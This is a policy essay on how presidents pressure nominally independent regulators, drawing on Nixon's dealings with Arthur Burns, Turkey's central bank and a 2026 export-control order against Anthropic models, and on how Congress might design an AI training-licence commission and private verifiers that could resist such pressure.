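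### Nixon and Arthur Burns

Richard Nixon partly blamed rising unemployment for his loss in the 1960 presidential election. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) recounts that in March of that year the economist Arthur Burns had warned him of a downturn before the election and urged looser credit, but Dwight Eisenhower's cabinet opposed this. As president, Nixon chose Burns to chair the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in, he joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently agree with him.

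Nixon chose his friend Arthur Burns to chair the Federal Reserve, but still pressed him directly. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used the White House's daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to count presidents' meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160, compared with Bill Clinton's six in eight years. These contacts included 17 with Burns in each of the last two quarters of 1971, as Nixon prepared for re-election.

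Nixon secretly taped some of these conversations. On 10 October 1971 Burns told him that banks already had plenty of money to lend and that the economy would recover. Nixon called the worry about excess liquidity "just bullshit". Two months later Burns phoned to say he had cut the discount rate, at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks, to 4.5%. He did this partly to put the committee that sets monetary policy "on notice" that he wanted more aggressive steps. Nixon told him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier policy, though two members recorded their reluctance.

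Nixon also used empty seats to pressure the chair. On 24 December his budget director, George Shultz, said it had been useful to discuss board appointments with Burns, so that Burns could see "he doesn't have complete control". Nixon never nominated Frederic Malek, apparently Burns's first choice for an open seat. An AI commission's chair who wanted congenial colleagues would likewise have a reason to please the president who picks them, even if the chair's own job were safe.

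It is harder to show that the pressure changed policy. Interest rates fell by more than half between January 1970 and early 1972, but the country had been through a recession and unemployment was still high. Drechsel cites an earlier estimate that in the last quarter of 1971 alone, policy eased by over 1.5 percentage points more than economic conditions explained. Committee votes also suggest that the pressure had an effect. Before the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes favoured tighter policy than Burns obtained, whereas 12 of the 17 between the election and Nixon's resignation favoured easier policy.

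In his private diary, Burns describes the pressure vividly but never admits that he gave in to it. The economist Robert Hetzel argues that Burns sincerely believed that causes such as union power, rather than monetary policy, were to blame for inflation. Abrams adds that the wage and price controls of August 1971, which Burns had long wanted, may have made him less worried about inflation. Burns may therefore have reached much the same policy on his own. If so, the appointment mattered more than the phone calls, because a president who picks someone with convenient beliefs has less need to bully him.

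Drechsel used the episode to estimate the economic effects of such pressure. In his statistical model, half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade without increasing output. The estimate depends on the assumption that politics was the main reason for the burst of contacts in late 1971, though adding a similar episode under Lyndon Johnson gives similar results.

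The Federal Reserve was able to raise rates again after the election. An AI commission that gave in to pressure once would find it harder to reverse the result, because the developer might have finished the model before the commissioners were willing to resist again.

### Money, rules and lawyers

A president can also act on the commission as an organisation. Donald Trump claimed broad powers to do so in Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). He exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Under the order:

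- independent commissions must send significant rules to a White House office for review before publishing them;
- the White House budget director may adjust a commission's spending to fit the president's priorities, and may forbid spending on a particular activity or project where the law allows;
- chairs must consult White House officials regularly, and each commission must create a post for a White House liaison;
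- the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind every executive employee, who may not argue otherwise in court without permission.

The review covers rules, not individual licences, so the White House could not use it to block a single training run. But it could delay a rule that raised the compute threshold, and more companies would then need licences each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already come under this kind of supervision. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* traces the commission's loss of independence to this order and to the later one that set licensing deadlines.

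A leader who controls the commission's spending could block a rival's training run or let a favoured developer's run start unchecked. If the commission's silence counts as refusal, the budget director could stop paying for the staff who review the rival's application, leaving the rival to wait indefinitely. If silence counts as permission, he could cut the engineers who would have examined the favoured developer's plan. The words "where the law allows" matter because Congress could appropriate money specifically for reviewing every application.

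Binding legal opinions may be the most powerful of these tools. Suppose the attorney general declares that a contractor's run for the government is not a "training run" under the statute. The commission's lawyers would have to advise the members that they had no authority over it. Members protected from dismissal could still vote to refuse a licence, but the president might then call their disobedience malfeasance. In *Seila Law* the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a policy disagreement is neglect of duty. It is less clear how judges would treat a commissioner who defied an official ruling on the law.

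A president who controls the commission's lawsuits can lose a case on purpose. In *Seila Law* the government agreed with the firm that the director's removal protection was unconstitutional, so the Court had to invite an outside lawyer to defend it. If a developer close to the president sued over a refused licence, the Justice Department could concede that the refusal was unlawful. To defend the refusal itself, the commission would need its own lawyers and a statutory right to use them, but the executive order would still forbid those lawyers to contradict the attorney general.

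### Making a member want to leave

A leader can pressure a commissioner into resigning even when the law protects the commissioner from dismissal. When Trump publicly told the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to resign, she could fight, with lawyers and much of the financial world on her side. An engineer on a little-known AI commission might prefer to resign and return to a well-paid job in industry.

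Some leaders can just wait for a term to end. For two decades India had extended every central bank governor's three-year term by two years. In 2016 critics publicly attacked Governor Raghuram Rajan for weeks, and he left when his three years ended. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, count this as a politically motivated departure although nobody dismissed him. If members of an AI commission could serve a second term, they would know before voting that the president might decide whether they got one.

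### The order against Anthropic

A leader may not need the commission's votes if another law lets him act against the same companies. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad, against two of Anthropic's AI models. The company had released one, Fable 5, to the public that week. It had restricted the other, Mythos 5, to a small group because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

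On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to advanced AI.

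The reason was a reported "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers could use it to reach the model's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

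The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, officials had also said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

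The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal officials its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. Bove adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale.

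Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. Trump's order of 2 June had called government review of new models voluntary and had expressly ruled out creating a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the threat of export controls made the review compulsory in practice. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

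No commission was involved. If a fully independent one had licensed both models' training, the order would have had the same effect. However, the order stopped only the use of finished models, not training. Export controls might still affect a training run indirectly. If a similar order covered a model in development, the developer would have to take every foreign engineer off the project, and many AI laboratories depend on foreign engineers.

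A president can use this lever to hold back a rival whose run the commission has approved, but not to license a run the commission has refused. For that, the president would need the members' votes or an exemption for government projects.

### Does legal independence predict real independence?

If leaders have so many other tools, a statute that protects officials may be a poor guide to how freely those officials act. Researchers have tested this for central banks by comparing the law with what governments do.

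One early measure of a central bank's actual independence was how often its governor changed. If the law gives governors five-year terms and a country has had six governors in ten years, somebody is probably forcing them out. Alex Cukierman and Steven Webb found in 1995 that governors changed more often where politics was unstable, according to *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (2020). The measure can't detect a lack of independence when a governor stays for decades by always obeying.

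Bolhuis and colleagues therefore looked at why each governor left and why the government chose the successor. They read news reports on 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024, and classed 50 of them, or 38%, as politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the rest. Their successors were more likely to belong to a political party when they took office (30% against 4%) and less likely to have made their careers in central banking. The share of political changes in a country was almost unrelated to its central bank's legal independence.

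Pressure on governors who stay in office shows a similar pattern. Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, searched analysts' country reports for signs of political pressure on 118 central banks in every quarter from 2010 to 2019. About 39% of the banks faced it at least once, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. A bank's legal independence was almost unrelated to how often it faced pressure. Inflation tended to rise after an episode even when the bank reportedly resisted.

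These results count against the assumption that a well-drafted removal clause is enough, but they do not prove that legal protection is useless. A leader who can give the central bank orders has no need to attack it in public, so strong protection could cause some of the pressure that Binder counted. Private pressure, such as a phone call, would also be missing from the reports. Binder found less pressure in highly democratic countries and in those with strong checks and balances, so a commission's independence may depend more on the institutions around it than on its removal clause.

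Governments that want control of a central bank often leave its governor in place. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric rose within a country, the central bank's legal independence fell by about 5 or 12 percentage points, depending on the index. Populist governments were no more likely than others to replace governors early. The researchers suspect that dismissal is too visible and damaging, and that pressure often makes it unnecessary.

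### Turkey

Turkey is the clearest example of a central bank whose strong legal protection did little in practice. The bank averaged 0.9 out of 1 on a legal index after 2010, close to the 90th percentile, yet Binder found reports of political pressure in 60% of quarters. Turkey also ranked first for how often its central bank gave in. Almost all of this happened before President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed a governor. Erdoğan wanted lower interest rates and insisted that high rates cause inflation, a view nearly all economists reject.

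In July 2018 a decree gave President Erdoğan sole power to appoint the governor of Turkey's central bank. A year later he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24%. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply and lasted sixteen months. Naci Ağbal replaced him in November 2020 and raised them again. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal in March 2021, two days after an increase to 19%, and chose Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party. Kavcıoğlu had cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year, although inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

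The high legal score is partly misleading because its data end in 2012, before the decree. Turkey's law then changed in time to allow the dismissals. Any leader who can rewrite the appointment rules by decree, or through a loyal parliament, could do the same to an AI commission. A US president would need Congress to amend the statute.

Each dismissal also told the next governor what would happen to anyone who resisted. Kavcıoğlu did not need a threat of his own.

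### Would markets punish interference?

Defenders of legal protection can accept all this and still argue that it deters interference by giving it consequences. A president who can quietly dismiss a central banker suffers no harm from doing so. One who has to break the law, or bully someone in public, may frighten investors into selling government bonds, which raises the government's borrowing costs and makes the president back down.

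The evidence on whether political pressure influences the Federal Reserve is mixed. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) used three language models to identify public political pressure in Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025, then checked how markets moved on those days. Each demand for lower rates reduced the interest rates traders expected over the next three months by about 0.01 percentage points. That is equivalent to making a quarter-point cut at the next meeting about four percentage points more likely. The effect was larger when the Board of Governors was politically aligned with the administration. If traders fully trusted the Federal Reserve's independence, the demands should not have changed their forecasts.

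Expected inflation and market volatility did not change, so investors mostly expected the pressure to work a little and did not react badly to it. But Baretti and colleagues cite early research on Trump's second term that found a harsher reaction, in which volatility and gold prices rose while shares and the dollar fell. Investors may tolerate ordinary demands and become alarmed only when a president seems ready to break the institution.

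Even a severe market reaction may not stop a determined leader. The lira fell by as much as 15% on the first trading day after Ağbal's dismissal, but Erdoğan persisted with low rates for two more years, until he won re-election in May 2023 and appointed a governor who raised them steeply. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) models such conflicts as a game between the government, the central bank and the market, and concludes that a populist government willing to endure a very damaging public conflict will often win concessions without changing the law. A leader who expects AI to keep him in power would accept a great deal of damage.

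The closest thing to a market test for AI came after the order against Anthropic. Jim Reid, a Deutsche Bank strategist, warned investors that customers "can't rely on something that could be switched off", as Axios (2026) reported on 17 June. Others expected foreign customers to switch to Chinese models they could run themselves. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, but Anthropic had made concessions by then, so there is no way to tell whether investors' worries hastened the decision.

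Markets would do less to protect a compute commission from political pressure than they do to protect a central bank. Bondholders lose money when a central bank gives in, because inflation reduces the value of what they are owed. But if a president forced a commission to license a dangerous training run, the developer's share price would probably rise. If he blocked a rival's run, the rival's shares would fall, but the favoured developer's might rise by as much.

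The cost would also fall on different people. When a government frightens bondholders, it pays more interest on its own debt and voters pay more for mortgages. When it frightens investors in AI, the companies bear most of the loss, which gives them a reason to reconcile with the president. Investors' losses could put serious political pressure on the government if AI shares made up enough of voters' pensions, but those voters would mostly want the commission to approve more runs.

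Markets can also react only to public information. The Federal Reserve announces its interest rate decisions at once, so traders can compare them with the state of the economy. If a president privately asked three commissioners to license a secret military run, traders would have no announcement to react to. Tapes and a diary that became public decades later showed historians how Nixon had treated Burns.

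## What could Congress still build?

Congress can no longer protect licensing commissioners from dismissal, so people who want to keep a compute veto away from the president need another source of independence. Some options keep the commission and rely on its voting rules. Others give part of the work to private bodies, whose leaders the president can't dismiss. The sponsors of the main bills in Congress accept a regulator under presidential control. To restrain a president, a design has to survive in court and be able to stop a training run, not just the release of a finished model. It also has to work when the president is the person misusing it.

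### Four votes out of five

Congress can still decide how many commissioners must agree before anyone gets a licence. *Slaughter* was about removing commissioners, and the Supreme Court has enforced a statutory quorum even when that left a board unable to act. If Congress set a strict voting rule, the president could still dismiss any commissioner, but the commission couldn't issue a licence without enough votes.

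Suppose the five-member AI commission has three allies of the president and two opponents, with a quorum of three. The president wants a licence for a model with its safeguards removed, and both opponents would refuse it. The table shows what happens as he dismisses the opponents.

| Votes needed for approval | Nobody dismissed | One opponent dismissed | Both opponents dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
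| Majority of sitting members | 3 of 5, passes | 3 of 4, passes | 3 of 3, passes |
| Four-fifths of sitting members | 60%, fails | 75%, fails | 100%, passes |
| Four votes, however many members sit | 3 votes, fails | 3 votes, fails | 3 votes, fails |

Requiring approval from a share of the sitting members is useless as a safeguard, because the president can dismiss his opponents until only allies remain and any required fraction is met. A fixed quorum helps a little, since without one a single ally would be enough. If the statute instead requires a fixed number of votes, a president who is short of that number can reach it only by adding members, which requires the Senate's consent. If that number is four and no party may hold more than three seats, at least one vote must also come from outside his party, though he could nominate a like-minded independent.

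Congress has used this kind of rule for the Federal Election Commission, which has six seats, no more than three of them held by one party, and needs four votes for most important decisions. The main drawback of the design is that the commission has had too few members to act on several occasions.

If an AI commission needed four of its five members' votes to license a training run, the president could stop all licensing by dismissing any two members. But this would also block his favoured developer. To license one company and refuse its rivals, he would need four reliable votes. The rule would therefore make it much harder to single out a rival, though it would do little to prevent a general halt. A general halt would anger the whole industry and be hard to hide. If the statute exempted government runs, however, the president could continue those while halting everyone else's.

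Approving a run must require four votes. If refusing one took four votes and inaction counted as approval, dismissing two members would let every pending run go ahead. The statute should also bar members from delegating their votes to staff.

More seats would make the commission harder to paralyse through vacancies. With *n* seats, a cap of *c* seats per party and *k* votes needed for approval, at least *k* − *c* votes must come from outside the president's party, and the commission can still reach *k* votes with up to *n* − *k* seats empty. Requiring four votes out of five with a cap of three, or five out of seven with a cap of four, means at least one vote must come from outside the president's party. The five-seat commission could work with one vacancy and the seven-seat commission with two, which is the recent average for a new president. Seven seats would be the better choice, even though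 extra seats do little to lengthen a president's wait for a majority.

### How much the Senate adds

Under a fixed count, a president who is one vote short needs the Senate to confirm a new commissioner. Senators could announce in advance that they will not confirm a replacement for any commissioner dismissed over a vote. This threat raises no constitutional problem, because senators are free to reject a nominee for any reason, but nothing would require them to carry it out.

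A friendly Senate would be much less of an obstacle. The delay at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was roughly six months. A delay that long matters if the president wants a model before the next election, but a president in the first year of a term can wait.

Requiring more than a simple majority to confirm commissioners would help, but Congress probably can't do this by statute. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but sets no such threshold for appointments. The Senate could adopt a sixty-vote rule, but a simple majority can set aside Senate rules, as one did for most nominations in 2013. The rule would therefore protect the compute veto only while the Senate is willing to oppose the president.

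### If a court removes the protection

Congress might still try to protect the commissioners from dismissal, for instance by making the commission a tribunal that only decides applications. The statute should then say what happens if the courts strike down that protection. They usually leave the rest of a statute in force, so the commission would keep its power while its members could be dismissed.

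- The licence requirement lapses. The president loses a legal means of blocking rivals, but a developer working for him can start any run it likes.
- The power to grant licences lapses and the ban on unlicensed runs stays. Nobody can lawfully start a large run until Congress passes a new law. The president could veto that law, so he could hold out for terms he liked while the industry pressed Congress to give in.
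- The power changes hands and goes to a holder outside the executive, such as a court, Congress itself or the states.
- The commission keeps the power, but approval takes more votes, for example five out of seven instead of four.

The last version is the easiest to defend, since Congress could have required five votes from the beginning. For the same reason, Congress should probably set that requirement at the outset, and then it would need no fallback.

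If the fallback applied only after a court struck down the commissioners' removal protection, a president could dismiss commissioners who, like Christopher Hanson, chose not to sue, and it would never take effect. The statute could instead make the dismissal itself the trigger, unless a court had found that the president had cause. The president's lawyers would object that Congress was penalising him for using a constitutional power. Congress could reply that it need not create a licensing power at all and may decide when one exists, and a court could side with either.

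### A private regulator

More radically, Congress could put the regulator outside the government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC. Brokers must join and fund it, and its board members don't work for the president.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed version for AI. Any company with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP or more would have to join. Member companies would elect some of the governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than company-elected ones. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A charge on compute providers would fund the body, partly because Thomas expects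 good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body on 14 July 2026. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit a model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. The same week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator resembling FINRA that would report to the SEC. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried, Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which Trump had not yet seen.

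Hassabis's body would review finished models, so it would hold no veto over training. Thomas's would go somewhat further. Its staff would audit how developers train their models, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests before deployment, but no company would need permission to begin a training run. Congress could require permission, but that requirement would run into the constitutional limit on what private bodies may do.

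### Why a private board cannot have the last word

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set working hours for the rest. Congress may use private bodies if a government agency supervises them. For example, the SEC must approve FINRA's rules.

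For a compute veto, the timing of that supervision matters as much as its extent. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business at once. Refusing a training licence would also take effect immediately, and the company could lose its place at the frontier even if it survived. A private board's refusal would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge if the supervising agency could reverse it.

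Suppose the board refuses to let a contractor train a model that the president wants. Under Thomas's scheme, the contractor could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. If the agency's head, whom the president can dismiss, granted the appeal, the president would get the training run without removing any governor. The contractor would then have no reason to go to court, and a rival or a worried citizen might have no right to.

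He could also block a rival that the board had approved. Thomas wants the supervisor to have the power to enforce the rules directly and to write its own if the board's response is inadequate. Those powers are meant to guard against a lazy or captured board, and partly to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but a hostile supervisor could use them against one company.

Thomas accepts that any supervising agency is now under political control, so he relies on the private board for independence and on limits to the supervisor's powers. The supervisor would have to take public comment, give reasons for its rules and stay within the subjects listed in the statute, and courts could review disputes. These limits would make interference slower and more visible. They would help a blocked company more than they would help anyone trying to stop a forced run, because the company would certainly have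 something to sue over.

The board is not fully insulated from the president either. In Thomas's plan, the supervisor may veto new governors, and the board's budget needs the supervisor's approval. A president could have the supervisor reject every candidate as terms ended, much as presidents already leave commission seats empty. A holdover clause would help too.

If the government had a larger role in choosing the governors, a court might stop treating the board as private. The accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund* was nominally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appointed its members, and both sides agreed that it was part of the government. The Court then struck down the members' protection from removal. Thomas suggests the statute might name the AI body's first independent governors, but this would be risky because the Constitution does not let Congress appoint officers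 of the United States.

The president could also influence the companies that elect the industry governors, because those companies want export licences and government contracts. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If the industry governors on an AI board with the same split voted together, they would need only two public governors for a majority.

Where the president may abuse the veto, the choice of institutional form matters a great deal because it determines who decides the final appeal. Nguyen and colleagues think this choice "was never the hard part" and worry more about funding, access to models and the poor state of safety testing. They have good reason to worry about all three.

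Congress might improve this design by making a seven-member government commission the supervisor and requiring five votes to reverse the private board's refusal. The president could dismiss commissioners, but he would still need five to vote for the run. A court might object that the private refusal would stand whenever fewer than five commissioners voted to reverse it. The defence would be that a government body had the power to reverse the refusal and had not done so. That argument is plausible but untested, and it would be weak if the commission had too few members to hear the appeal.

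None of this would restrain a department that trained a model itself. FINRA's members are companies, and a court is very unlikely to let a private board veto the armed forces' own project.

Thomas points out that the president could begin without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers. That would be quick, but the president could also withdraw support from a body set up this way.

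### Outside verifiers

Two other writers responded to *Slaughter* by proposing a smaller role for private bodies. Freedman's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues that measuring a model's dangers should be separate from deciding what to do about them. Accredited private testers, called independent verification organisations, would compete to do the measuring. Officials would keep every coercive decision, including fines and halts. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification.

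An independent commission that only tests and reports its findings should survive in court, because it would exercise little or no government power. But it would have no veto, so if it found a planned run unacceptably dangerous, an official whom the president can dismiss would decide whether to stop it.

The case for verifiers therefore rests on what other people could do with their findings. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, uses the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example. The government did not disclose its evidence and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, so outsiders had no good way to judge how serious it was. A respected tester could have told Congress. Such a tester might also expose a forced run if it had access to the plan before training began.

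Wilf-Townsend does not think private regulators could or should be completely independent of the government. He sees them as a partial buffer, since the president could not dismiss an auditor's leaders "by letter on a Friday evening". He suggests long contracts and a formal process before the government can end one.

Those details matter because somebody has to decide who counts as a verifier. The *Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from June 2026, gave that job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Freedman expects a verifier that loses its independence to lose its accreditation. But an administration could also withdraw a verifier's accreditation for reporting that a favoured model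 was dangerous. The statute would need to list the grounds for withdrawal and let the verifier keep working while it appealed to a court.

Verifiers may also be too close to the developers. Wilf-Townsend cites Esther Duflo and colleagues' study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors systematically under-reported pollution when the factories chose and paid them. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI statute could copy all of these measures, though random assignment requires several competent firms.

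*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that an independent private market for AI testing does not exist yet, so the government must do the testing first. ARI would let approved private firms take over gradually, but insists that no arrangement of them "can ever substitute" for the government's authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing.

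ARI is right that a verifier cannot stop a company that ignores its report. But ARI's argument is weaker when the danger comes from the government, because an official who wants a dangerous model trained will not use the government's authority to stop it. Government testers are independent of the laboratories, but they work for the president. An outside verifier is most useful as a second opinion, and a statute could require one even if government staff did the main tests.

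Congress could also give a verifier's report some legal effect without giving the verifier a veto. A statute might bar any department from spending money on a large training run until the relevant congressional committees had had an outside report on the plan for, say, sixty days. Major U.S. arms sales already have a similar waiting period. The AI rule would be fairly secure legally because Congress controls federal spending and no private person would make the decision. The wait would not stop a run by itself, but it would give Congress time to act before the model existed. The president can skip the arms sales wait by declaring an emergency, and an AI statute would be much weaker if it copied that exception.

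The White House has started to require audits on its own authority. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. This may improve safety at the companies, but if the White House decides what the auditors examine and who sees the results, the auditors will be poorly placed to warn anyone about the president.

### The bills before Congress

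The three main bills of December 2026 are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Two other proposals, one narrower and one more drastic, would also rely on department heads. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the narrower one, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the other, by Sanders and Casar, would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence police its permanent ban.

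| Bill | Who would hold the power | Power over training | Power over release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce | Can suspend development | Can suspend deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | No licence needed to train | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Can require limits on growth in capabilities or on development inputs | Can block release |
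| "Kill switch" bill | Homeland Security | No licence needed to train | Can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New AI department | Pauses advanced development, then bans superintelligence | Covers development first |

The president could dismiss the head of every department in the table at will. The director of CAISI, at Commerce, would probably be no safer, because whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise. The centre's independence is already in doubt. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

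Only some of the bills would cover training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a power in the July version to suspend a model's "development or deployment". Development presumably includes training, so the government could interrupt a run, but a developer would not need permission to start one.

The standard in that version is also very flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls risk mitigation acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two officials could weigh the same test results differently. A secretary who wanted to please the president could decide that a friendly company's model was worth the risk and a rival's was not, and bad faith would be hard to prove in court. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a congressional auditing office would report each year on whether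 the bill's private verifiers remained independent of the laboratories. A report on their independence from the White House would be just as useful.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a compute veto. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision letting CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is an input, so a company might have to promise that its next run would use no more than twice the compute of its last. The provision resembles a speed limit more than a licence, and its strength would depend on whether CAISI could reject a bound that a company set too high. The bill would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The evaluators could discover a secret project early, but they would report to a department the president controls and might learn a good deal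 about his opponents' models.

None of these bills would do much to stop a president who wanted a dangerous model trained. He would only need to keep the responsible official from interfering. He could also block a rival more easily than he can now, because the official would have clear statutory authority to do so.

The best argument for the bills is that the president already uses informal powers of this kind, as the order against Anthropic showed. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that as of October the administration had not published its framework for vetting models, so outsiders did not know which models it covers. A statute would at least make the criteria public and give a blocked company something to cite in court. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise due process. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*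 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a serious and immediate danger.

The emergency power is still the part of the bill a president could most easily abuse. The commerce secretary would get it almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, frontier training compute would grow about elevenfold at the rate Epoch AI measured. The secretary could also halt a rival's model before federal safety standards existed to judge it by. Congress could reduce the danger by making each emergency order expire after thirty days unless five members of a seven-member panel voted to extend it. The president could dismiss panel members too, but that would make it harder to get five votes, and without them the company could resume work.
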